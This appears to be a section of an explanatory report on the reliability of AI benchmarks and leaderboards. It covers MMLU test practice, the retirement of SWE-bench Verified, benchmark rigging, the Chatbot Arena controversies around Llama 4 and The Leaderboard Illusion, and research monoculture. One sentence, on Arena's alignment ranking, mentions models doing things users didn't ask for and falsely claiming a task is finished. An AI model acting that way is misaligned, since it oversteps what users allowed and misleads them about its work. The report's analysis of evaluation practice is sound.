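Another experiment suggests that memorised questions were not the main cause of newer models' lead on MMLU. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, testers normally check which answer a model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, and newer models had no lead on either. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options, the newer models led by 11 or 12 points. When they removed the options from MMLU, the lead almost disappeared. The newer models were better at multiple-choice tests but didn't seem to know more.

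Practice also changed the rankings. Qwen 1.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, had looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and the older Pythia models. After all the models had the same amount of practice, no family was better than the others relative to the computing power used to train it.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare practising for a benchmark to training at high altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave some runners an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. Hardt's proposal to give every model equal practice follows the same reasoning. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2026). On average, two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time without equal practice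 and 88% of the time with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

That is strong evidence that unequal preparation had distorted the rankings. But the models in the second study had at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the leading companies' models are far larger. The method also measures what a model could do after more training, while someone who wants to use a chatbot as is still needs to know how well it performs without that training.

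### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Contamination played a larger part in the decline of SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming. In each of its 500 tasks, a model is given a real problem report from an open-source project and has to fix the code. The model succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after engineers checked 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and removed unsuitable ones.

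On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many tasks were faulty. Engineers examined 138 tasks that the o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. For example, one task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

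That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so better programming would add only about three more points.

The second reason is contamination. OpenAI used another model to probe GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for what they had memorized about each task. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise, though earlier models may have solved some of them too.

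The Decoder points out that OpenAI competes on this benchmark and may benefit if people distrust its rivals' scores. But OpenAI also published evidence against its own model, which makes the finding of contamination easier to believe. It didn't estimate how much contamination raised each model's score, so we can't tell whether the ranking was wrong or all the scores were inflated by similar amounts.

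OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that advice within five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on the full public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate is right, at least ten of those 80 points came from broken tasks. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. To pass others, a model had to guess or remember a requirement that the task didn't state.

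Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI released neither audit's task-by-task results, so outsiders can't remove the faulty tasks and recalculate the rankings. He also found that OpenAI and Anthropic had mentioned signs of memorisation in footnotes to their product launches while advertising the scores. He wants every leaderboard to publish its audits, its checks for leaks and a separate score on any cleaner subset.

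### How many tests a developer would have to rig

Operators can also make a ranking harder to distort by changing how they combine scores. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark with many tasks as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Training a model on a task's test data is like bribing a voter to move one candidate up the ballot. For each model, they calculated the smallest number of tasks a developer would have to train on to put it in first place.

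A plain average is easy to rig because huge gains on a few tasks can lift a model to the top. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a model that averages 70% needs 285 extra points in total (5 × 57) to catch a leader that averages 75%. Raising a subject from 40% to 100% adds 60 points, so doing this in five subjects is enough. If models are ranked by average win rate instead, a model's result in each subject is the share of models that it matches or beats. A jump to 100% then counts no more than narrowly passing every other model, so the developer has to rig many more subjects.

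Gordienko and colleagues applied four rules to MMLU and to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Under one of them, pairwise majority, the winner must match or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks.

| Rule for combining scores | MMLU: tasks to rig, out of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard: tasks to rig, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
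| Average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

These figures are for the middle-ranked model in each table, and a strong model needs fewer. Three of the 22 models on MMLU could be in first place after training on five subjects or fewer if the ranking uses a plain average, but only the existing leader could if it uses the average win rate.

They also proved that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to rig is NP-hard under the average win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. This offers little protection in practice, since ordinary software found the answer for both benchmarks.

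The calculation assumes that training on a task raises its score to 100% and leaves the other scores unchanged. The first assumption makes rigging look too easy, because leaked questions may help only partly. The second may make it look too hard, because practice with multiple-choice questions raises scores across all of MMLU at once, and no rule for combining subjects can correct for that. With the average win rate, the order of two models can also depend on which others are in the table, as Hardt's example of weak newcomers illustrated. Partly for this reason, the operators of HELM, who had used the average win rate at first, chose a plain average for the HELM Capabilities leaderboard in 2025.

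### What would settle it

The image and Kaggle studies support the view that leaderboards speed up research, because the rankings stayed largely intact through years of competition. Developers of language models, however, began to train for the tests, and some of the apparent progress came only from that practice, which supports the critics. SWE-bench Verified is weaker evidence for the critics than it appears, because competition didn't cause the faulty tasks but only raised scores enough for the faults to matter.

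Evidence from both periods supports the view that the reliability of rankings depends on the rules. Hidden test sets and long tests limited the damage to rankings on Kaggle, and fine-tuning language models on the same data before testing brought their rankings back into agreement. But the rules that worked on Kaggle don't control what a company puts in its training data, and no leaderboard can make a company submit its best model for fine-tuning.

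A direct test would compare benchmarks that companies compete on heavily with similar ones that they mostly ignore. For each benchmark, independent testers would write 5,000 new questions following the original instructions and keep them secret. They would then run every ranked model on the old and new questions, once as released and once after giving each model the same amount of training on that type of question. With 5,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 80% is under 0.6 points, so the test should usually detect a real difference of two points.

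If competition damages rankings, the order of models should change more on popular benchmarks than on ignored ones. If equal practice restores the old order, preparation caused the change, and operators could correct for it. If the order changes just as much on the ignored benchmarks, the rankings were never very reliable and competition isn't the cause. Testers could use each set of questions only once under Sculley and colleagues' rule about leaks.

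## How AI companies compete on leaderboards ranked by users' votes

Users of an arena write new questions every day, which removes the main weakness of a fixed test. But a model's rank depends on which models it is compared with, who votes, how often the site shows it and which version its maker enters. AI companies can influence some of these factors, and the operator controls the others.

Nearly all the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and, in January 2026, simply Arena.

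### What an arena rank depends on

An arena score only describes how a model does against other models, unlike a test score such as 912 out of 1,000 birds correctly named, which stays the same whoever else enters. LMArena fixes the scale by giving one old model a permanent score of 1,114 and calculating all the other scores relative to it, according to its *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

Scores near the top are close. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) mention in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model beat the 20th in only 58% of votes. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a lead of 56 points, or about three points per place, so a small gain can lift a model several places.

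The voters also change over time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an outside audit of the arena, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Suppose model A beats model B in 53% of English votes but only 44% of the rest. A wins 50.8% of all votes with the 2023 mix of languages and 49.1% with the 2025 mix, so B overtakes it although neither model has changed. The mix of topics can affect rankings in the same way. One sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. A company can therefore raise its model's rank by improving its answers on the topics arena users favor, even if its paying customers ask about other things.

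Showing a model to users more often makes its score more precise and gives its maker more real prompts to learn from, but it doesn't directly raise the score.

A company can privately test several variants of an unreleased model and release the one that voters like best. In one well-known case, a company released a different version from the one voters had liked.

### Llama 4

In March 2025, while preparing to release its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private variants in the arena. It released the models on 5 April and advertised an arena score of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it in second place. The arena entry was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and Meta's announcement called it an experimental chat version, but the Maverick that people could download was a different model. Users who compared the two noticed that the arena version wrote longer, chattier answers with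 a lot of emojis.

In a statement that week, reproduced in Willison (2025), the arena's operator said it was releasing more than 2,000 of the model's battles (head-to-head votes) so that people could judge for themselves. It also said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference", and promised to update the arena's rules. The downloadable version entered the arena a few days later and ranked 32nd.

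The 30-place gap between the experimental version of Maverick and the version people could download is far too large to be luck. Voters did prefer the experimental version, so in a sense its ranking was correct. But anyone who downloaded Maverick because of that ranking got a model that voters liked much less. Meta could have done this with a single variant, so the episode doesn't help much in judging whether testing 27 variants was unfair.

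### What Singh and colleagues found

Singh and colleagues published their audit at the end of April. Many of them worked for Cohere, a Canadian AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, and the rest were at universities and a non-profit laboratory. They had become suspicious in late 2024, when the arena seemed to be showing one of Cohere's open models less often than competing models. When they asked the operators, they learned that some companies were testing several variants privately.

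"The Leaderboard Illusion" analyzes records of about 2 million Chatbot Arena battles, covering 243 public models from 42 companies and laboratories between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, the researchers also gathered about 5,800 battles from the site and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. They found 27 variants from Meta, ten from Google, one from the small startup Reka and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images.

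Some companies also received more battles and data than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, while no model from Reka exceeded 3.3%. Over the whole period, Google received an estimated 19.2% of the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. Proprietary models, which only their makers can run or license, received 61.4%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7%, and the 41 fully open-source models, whose makers also share materials such as training data, received 8.9%.

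The gap per model was smaller than the gap in these totals. If the other 119 models were all proprietary, the average proprietary model got about 1.4 times as much data as the average open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as the average open-source one. Large companies received so much data partly because they entered so many models. When Cohere experimented with entering three variants instead of one, its share of the prompts collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Companies that ran their own models also saw every prompt those models received, while companies whose models ran on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data.

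The arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models named only 47. It had dropped 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones, so a proprietary model was nearly twice as likely to stay as the others.

Removing a model can also distort the scores of those that remain. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task, with users gradually moving from one kind to the other. When one model was removed halfway through, all four ended up in the wrong order, because its old results still counted but came mostly from the first kind of task. The researchers chose how strong each model was, so the simulation doesn't show that removals have distorted the real leaderboard.

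### Training on the arena's own data

Singh and colleagues then tested how much a company could gain from the data. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model, changing only the share of training examples that came from the arena. Each copy answered ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts, and another AI model compared its answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
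|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. This may be partly because arena users repeat prompts. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had learned to do well in the arena without improving in general. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and a model could become much better at conversation without knowing more answers. A fairer check would have been to let people who don't use the arena compare the three versions on their own questions.

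### The operator's reply

Arena answered the audit on its blog. It denied having an "unstated policy" on private testing and pointed to rules published in March 2024 by LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the arena at the time. Those rules let companies test an unreleased model anonymously, see the result in private and withdraw the model. But they described the procedure for one model, and Arena promised in its reply to "explicitly state" in future that companies could test several. The rules therefore disclosed private testing but could have been much clearer about how much of it companies could do. Private testing was common, and in April 2025 Arena counted more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside just over 400 public models.

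Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that anyone could enter as many variants as Arena had the capacity to test, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January, two or three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. According to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had never entered a private variant before it began experimenting for the audit. Even if the rule was open to everyone, companies that knew about it had an advantage.

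Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its battles, not 8.8%. Both sides were roughly right, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' own total to 38.6%. Arena agreed that it showed the best models more often, but said it did so to please users, regardless of which company had made the models.

Arena had a stronger objection to the training experiment, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues defend using ArenaHard by citing a 98.6% correlation between its results and arena rankings. But that correlation comes from models in general and may not hold for a model trained on arena data, which could improve more on one test than on the other.

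### How much private testing is worth

The sharpest disagreement was over how many points a company gains by choosing the best of many variants. In the audit's original simulation, the gain was about 100 points. Arena replied in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation had drawn scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width and hadn't simulated any votes. When Arena simulated 3,000 votes for each of 50 identical variants, the best variant's score was only about 11 points too high. Singh and colleagues then redid their simulation with votes and found a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants.

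Arena simulated copies of one model, whose scores differ only by chance, while Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differed in ability. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, chance would contribute a standard error of only about 6 points, so about 47 of the 50 points would remain when new people voted.

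So most of the gain could be real, in that arena users do prefer the chosen variant. Arena thinks this is how a leaderboard should work. "A good benchmark should help people find the best model," it wrote. But even a real gain is unfair if one company gets 27 tries and another doesn't know it can have more than one. The gain may also mean little to people whose preferences differ from those of arena voters.

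Cohere also tried this on the live site, entering two identical copies of a small model. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Arena pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. With margins of about 20 points, two identical models should differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is ordinary luck. Both sides could agree on that, but they disagree about whether it matters. Arena emphasises that the scores are statistically indistinguishable, while Singh and colleagues emphasise that a company could still advertise the higher one.

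Arena's other defence is that luck disappears as new votes come in, but this takes time. If 3,000 lucky votes stay in the calculation, 2,000 new ones would reduce an 11-point advantage to between 6 and 7 points, which is still enough to raise a model about two places near the top.

### Which rules changed

Singh and colleagues revised the audit in May 2025, adding margins of error to the results from the live site. They kept their four main conclusions, which concerned private testing, unequal data, the benefit of training on that data, and the effect of removals. They presented all four again at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Arena's current rulebook, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, fully adopts one of the five changes they had requested.

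| What Singh and colleagues asked for | Arena's current rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | No. Companies get the results privately and may withdraw a variant |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No. Companies may test several, if Arena has the capacity |
| Remove proprietary and open models in equal proportions | No such rule |
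| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty fastest | Partly. Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, but Arena can adjust this |
| List every model it removes | Yes |

If a company tested a model before release, Arena now also marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. A company that wants a score on the leaderboard before general release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the score if the company doesn't release that model. This rule would have disqualified the experimental Maverick. Since November 2025, Arena has also shown the best and worst rank that each model could plausibly have.

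These rules deal fairly well with luck and with switching models, but they do little about unequal access. Arena still gives companies conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models, so a company that tests more variants learns more about the voters.

### Why it pays to enter a copy

Companies could also get extra chances without private testing, by entering the same model more than once. Hays and colleagues, at MIT, studied this case, with every entry public. They assumed ideal voters who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so that any problem would come from the limited number of votes.

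Suppose three companies each enter one model on a leaderboard, and the models, called Amber, Blue and Coral, are equally good. Luck decides their order, so each has a one in three chance of coming first. Amber's maker then enters a copy of it under another name. The company now has two of the four entries, so its chance of coming first rises to one in two, and each rival's chance falls to one in four.

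Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect. A copy also changes which opponents each model faces, which can help or hurt the company that submitted it, but they proved that this second effect is small when there are many votes. Copying therefore helps whenever a model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning. A model far behind gains almost nothing on the overall leaderboard, though it might still win a narrower one, such as a leaderboard for cheap or open-weight models.

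The proposed remedy is a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each company ranks its own models before the votes come in. If the votes put any of those models in a different order, the models affected all get the lowest of their scores. In the example, Amber's maker ranks the original above the copy, so if the votes put the copy first, both get the original's lower score.

| Entry | Score from votes | Ordinary place | Score under the new rule | New place |
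|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber's copy | 1,409 | 1 | 1,396 | Tied for 3 |
| Blue | 1,404 | 2 | 1,404 | 1 |
| Coral | 1,399 | 3 | 1,399 | 2 |
| Amber | 1,396 | 4 | 1,396 | Tied for 3 |

The copy had luckier votes, but the company had ranked it below the original, so both get 1,396 and Blue wins. If the original had been luckier, it would have kept its own score. Either way, the company's best score is the one the original earned, and its chance of winning returns to one in three. Giving both models their average, 1,402.5, would still have let the copy raise the company's best score by 6.5 points.

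The rule can hurt an honest company that enters two different models and wrongly guesses which one voters will prefer. Hays and colleagues report that in simulations based on arena data, the rule made the overall ranking more accurate even when companies sometimes guessed wrong. A bigger limitation is that the rule only works on models the operator ranks. If a company tests 20 variants privately and enters one, there is no other entry to compare it with. To apply the rule to private variants, Arena would have to keep them in the ranking.

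### What Arena's records could show

Arena already has most of the data needed to measure how much of a top rank comes from strategy. It could publish the company's name, test dates, vote count and score for every private variant. It could also publish two scores for every released model, one from votes during testing and one from votes after release.

Suppose a company tested 20 variants of a model, with an average score of 1,400. The best scored 1,450 in testing, but 1,444 from new votes after its release. Of its 50-point lead over the average, 6 points were luck and 44 came from arena users preferring it. Researchers could ask people outside the arena to compare it with the rejected variants. If they preferred it by the equivalent of only 10 points, the remaining 34 would reflect tastes specific to arena voters.

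Researchers who knew how many prompts each company receives every month could also check whether companies that get more data later improve more in the arena than elsewhere. Arena says anyone can audit its leaderboard, because it has published its ranking code and a fraction of its data. But an audit of the public scores can't reveal how many variants a company discarded.

### Who pays the operator

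The arena was a university project until April 2025, when its founders turned it into a company. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the time that they had promised to stay neutral but hadn't decided how to make money. That September they launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, which gives AI companies and other businesses detailed results based on users' votes.

| Funding round | Amount raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
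|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | About $0.6 billion | Paid service not yet launched |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million |

Arena raised $200 million in its latest reported funding round, a Series B led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures (HedgeCo, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). The investment arms of Dell and Salesforce also took part. Lightspeed had previously invested in Anthropic and Khosla in OpenAI, so Arena's lead investors have also backed companies that it ranks.

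Those companies are also potential customers. According to the investment researchers at Sacra, customers pay by the number of battles, votes and prompts they use, so Arena earns more when they test more. This gives Arena little reason to adopt the limit on variants that Singh and colleagues wanted.

Arena has answered the charge of a conflict of interest mainly by promising, when it launched the paid service, to evaluate all models by the same method, "with no preferential treatment". It also funds independent research on AI evaluation, although researchers who depend on Arena's money may be less willing to criticise it. None of the evidence shows that a company has bought a better rank.

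Arena has begun to rank models on safety as well, which raises the stakes. In an October announcement quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), Arena called for a neutral third party to check that AI is safe in real use and said it was taking on that role. Its new alignment ranking measures, among other things, whether models do things users didn't ask for or falsely say they have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first version, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. If Arena published how much each company pays it, outsiders could at least check whether its biggest customers do better in its rankings than on other tests.

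## Whether leaderboards narrow what the field works on

Arena's new alignment ranking gives every AI company the same reason to work on whatever it measures. Critics worry that a field responding to the same few scores could become a monoculture, where most researchers pursue one approach or most developers build models with the same strengths.

Researchers could converge on the same datasets, the same methods or models with the same strengths, and any of these can happen without the others. In the 1960s several laboratories tried different methods on the same dataset, Highleyman's punch cards. Today two companies can train the same kind of neural network and get models that are good at different things. The evidence of narrowing is much better for datasets and methods than for models' strengths.

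### The same few datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, made the first measurements across the whole field. They downloaded the Papers With Code records in June 2021 and counted how often papers used each dataset. Their main analysis covers 2,063 datasets, 26,691 papers and 133 tasks.

To measure concentration they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 when papers use all of a task's datasets equally often, and 1 when they all use the same one. For a task with n datasets, it is

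G = (sum of the differences in use between every pair of datasets) / ((n − 1) × total uses)

Suppose papers on a task use four datasets 60, 25, 10 and 5 times. The differences between the six pairs of counts are 35, 50, 55, 15, 20 and 5, which add up to 180, so G is 180 / (3 × 100), or 0.60. The median task in 2020 also had a G of 0.60. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that G rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. In the example, G would have risen by that much if papers had earlier used the four datasets 50, 30, 13 and 7 times.

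Many of the popular datasets came from somewhere else. The table shows the median task in each group.

| | All tasks | Computer vision | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use that went to datasets borrowed from other tasks | 57.8% | 71.9% | 27.4% |
| Share of datasets that researchers made for the task itself | 62.5% | 53.3% | 76.0% |

Researchers in most areas made more datasets than they borrowed from other areas, but they used the borrowed ones more. In image generation, only about 7% of papers tested their programs on data made for image generation. Language researchers, however, mostly used their own field's datasets, and concentration on a few datasets rose more slowly there, if at all. Koch and colleagues suggest that text may be easier to collect and label than images, but they leave the question open.

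The Gini coefficient can rise even when a field is spreading out. Suppose researchers add four new datasets to the example and use each of them once. The leading dataset's share falls from 60% to 58%, but G rises from 0.60 to 0.77 because hardly anyone uses the four new datasets. An alternative measure that Koch and colleagues tried, based on entropy, has the same problem. Some of the increase they found may therefore come from new datasets that were rarely used.

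Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, examined 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from a later copy of the same website. Only about half had results from three or more points in time. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%, and in vision the top 5% matched the other 95%. Age explains a good part of this imbalance, because older datasets have had longer to attract users. Among datasets whose first results dated from 2018, the top 22% in language and the top 21% in vision appeared in as many papers as the rest.

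To find what popular datasets have in common, Ott and colleagues also compared 20 of the most used datasets from 2018 with 20 of the least used. Seven of the popular ones had come with their own leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones had. This is the most direct evidence in either study that leaderboards concentrate research, but it is weak. The popular datasets also covered more tasks, and half of them came from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones. A team that runs a leaderboard has probably put more work into the data as well. Datasets that began in a competition were no more popular than others.

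Benchmarks require some concentration, because programs can be compared only if they are run on the same test. Concentration does more harm when the popular data are bad. Face-recognition research relied heavily on eight datasets, several of which had serious racial and gender biases, while police forces were already using the technology. The creators of two of the eight later withdrew them, in one case after a controversy over privacy.

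### Who makes the tests

People who make popular datasets have some influence over what other researchers work on. Koch and colleagues credited each dataset to the institution of its last-named author, usually the senior one, and found that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use. Bernard Koch told AIhub that the comparison covered about 400 institutions. With looser rules about what counts as use, the number of institutions accounting for more than half fell to nine, led by Princeton, where ImageNet began.

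This pattern seems to have continued with language models. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, compared the makers of 418 models with the makers of 134 benchmarks. They scored each benchmark's influence as

influence = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars)

where stars are bookmarks on GitHub, and divided the score equally among the authors' institutions. The top institution had about 31% of all influence, and the top three had about 49%. Making models was much less concentrated. The most prolific developer had produced about 17% of the models, and by the end of 2024 more than 150 organisations had released at least one. The influence of the leading benchmark makers hadn't changed significantly over time.

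The exact shares may be inaccurate. Cebrian and colleagues asked a language model to infer where the authors worked rather than looking it up, and "unknown" ended up among the ten best-connected institutions. They also report the Gini coefficient of institutions' influence as 0.89 in the text but 0.675 in a table of checks.

They then simulated how a few benchmarks come to dominate. At each step, a newcomer either publishes a new benchmark or picks an existing one. A benchmark with four times the past use of another is eight times as attractive, but people also tire of tests that others have overused. In the simulation, new benchmarks broke up the concentration, while a stronger dislike of overused tests made little difference.

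There are two reasons to doubt that this advice would help anyone who wants more variety. In the simulation, concentration collapsed once about one newcomer in 10,000 published a benchmark, and each run had only 10,000 steps. About one new benchmark per run seems far too few to have such an effect. Real researchers also kept making new datasets between 2015 and 2020, but most papers went on using the old ones.

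### How deep learning crowded out other methods

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch, who led the study of datasets, and the sociologist David Peterson argue that benchmarks also helped to narrow the field's methods. They interviewed 45 people, including officials who had introduced benchmarking at DARPA and NIST and researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Apple. They also analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues.

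The argument starts from how other sciences judge new work. Biologists, for example, consider whether a result is accurate, but also whether it is simple, explains anything and gives others something to build on. This process takes years and doesn't produce a single score. In AI, benchmarking replaced most of it with a measure of predictive accuracy, which anyone can check in an afternoon.

For about 25 years this did little to reduce variety. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were each popular for a time, partly because computers were too slow and datasets too small for any of them to perform much better than the others. Editors and theorists also still asked for other qualities. Many papers in those years included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which favored methods that could learn from little data.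 Later papers mostly replaced the curve with a table of final scores.

According to Koch and Peterson, AlexNet had almost the same design as a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989. The big difference was size. Graphics chips let the Toronto team train 60 million parameters, compared with about 10,000 in LeCun's network. Other methods couldn't make nearly as much use of the new chips or of ImageNet's million-odd photographs. From then on, the safest way to publish a record was to take the best existing network and improve it slightly, often by making it bigger.

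A newer version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes the relationship between benchmarking and deep learning as a "symbiosis". Benchmarks reward accuracy, which is what large networks are best at. Large networks are also very hard to interpret, so reviewers have little besides scores to judge them by, which makes benchmarks even more important.

Funding strengthened the loop. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Several people at large companies told Koch and Peterson that firms like theirs had locked the field into scaling. A principal scientist at Apple said that real intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that with more data and computation "at least you are guaranteed" some improvement.

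To check this history against publications, Koch and Peterson searched the 90,000 papers for terms linked to five approaches and estimated how fast new papers on each appeared. Deep learning papers began to increase rapidly in 2013. Output on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the growing field shrank. If researchers publish 200 papers a year on support vector machines while the field grows from 2,000 papers a year to 8,000, the method's share drops from 10% to 2.5%.

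This is milder crowding out than the word "monoculture" suggests. About as many papers as before still appeared on the older methods, and deep learning grew mainly through additional papers. The count also treats deep learning as one approach, although it includes networks with quite different designs and purposes, so it may overstate how uniform the field has become.

### Whether deep learning simply worked better

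A rival explanation is that researchers switched to deep learning because it worked better. LeCun took this view in 2017, after two researchers compared deep learning to alchemy in an award speech. He replied that sticking to weaker methods because you understand the theory is like looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know they are somewhere else.

He had a strong case, because AlexNet had beaten the runner-up by a margin too large for a change of fashion to explain. Koch and Peterson's own history also supports him. Researchers had competed on benchmarks since 1987, but they settled on one method only after fast chips and a huge dataset arrived.

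Benchmarks had also overturned an earlier orthodoxy, held by linguists who looked down on statistical methods. In DARPA's 1987 speech-recognition contest, the statistical system only narrowly beat its rule-based rival, but it won easily the next year, when more teams entered.

The field was not especially open before 1987 either. It had many rival theories, but for decades most of DARPA's money went to a small circle. Edward Feigenbaum, who belonged to that circle, remembered that students of a few founders were "in" and others were out. A young researcher with an unusual idea may have had a better chance in a contest.

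Koch and Peterson could respond by asking what "better" means. They accept that deep learning is more accurate, but object that accuracy became the only thing that counted, when older methods needed less data and electricity and were easier to explain. If ImageNet's organisers had allowed only 1,000 training photographs, or had ranked entries by accuracy per dollar, AlexNet might have lost.

If benchmarks did drive the field's progress, as Hardt believes, the important question is how much the field gave up for it. François Chollet, then a prominent engineer at Google, told Koch and Peterson that companies had gone from training runs costing $1 million to runs costing $100 million, for models that were "maybe 2X better". He expected the field to explore new directions once the gains from scaling slowed. Models have kept improving quickly since that interview, so companies have had little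 reason to stop scaling.

Deep learning probably won on its merits, but benchmarks may explain why its rivals lost attention so fast. To check, one could compare parts of computer science that had many leaderboards in 2012 with parts that had few. If deep learning took over just as quickly in the parts with few, researchers adopted it because it was useful to them, and leaderboards mattered less than Koch and Peterson think.

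### Why rivals might specialise

Companies that all build large neural networks can still build models with different strengths. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, by Naveen Raman, Fei Fang and Yiling Chen, uses game theory to work out when they will. Each developer decides how much to invest in each of several capabilities, such as coding or mathematics. Its payoff is

payoff = weighted average chance of beating a rival − cost of investment

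where the weights reflect how much each capability counts in the evaluation. Developers differ in how well they turn investment into ability. If they are all the same in this respect, the game has an equilibrium in which they all build models with identical strengths.

One of the paper's examples has two developers and two equally weighted capabilities, which we can call code and writing. One developer has a comparative advantage in code and the other in writing. Every model starts with a Bradley-Terry strength of 1 in each capability. Investing x raises a developer's strength to 1 + x in its better capability, but only to the fourth root of 1 + x in the other. Each unit of investment costs 1/18, on a scale where a guaranteed win is worth 1.

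Suppose each developer invests one unit in what it does best and nothing in the other capability. The code specialist then has a strength of 2 in code against its rival's 1, so it wins two-thirds of the comparisons on code. Its rival has the same advantage in writing, so the code specialist wins only one-third of those comparisons. A little more investment in code would return exactly its cost, 1/18 per unit, while the same investment in writing would return only 1/36. Neither developer has a reason to change, so both remain specialists even though the same leaderboard ranks them.

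The developers keep specialising only if each has a large enough advantage in one capability over the other. In the example, each is a quarter as productive in its weaker capability as in its stronger one. If each were more than half as productive in its weaker capability, it would start investing in that one too, and the two models would become more alike.

In another example, the evaluation gives one capability 65% of the weight. The two developers have very different talents and invest in different things, but both investments mainly improve that capability. Their models score 0.99999 on the paper's similarity scale, where 1 means two models have their strengths in identical proportions. If an evaluation gives one capability enough weight, a monoculture can therefore arise even among companies that have little in common.

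### Relative strengths in the arena

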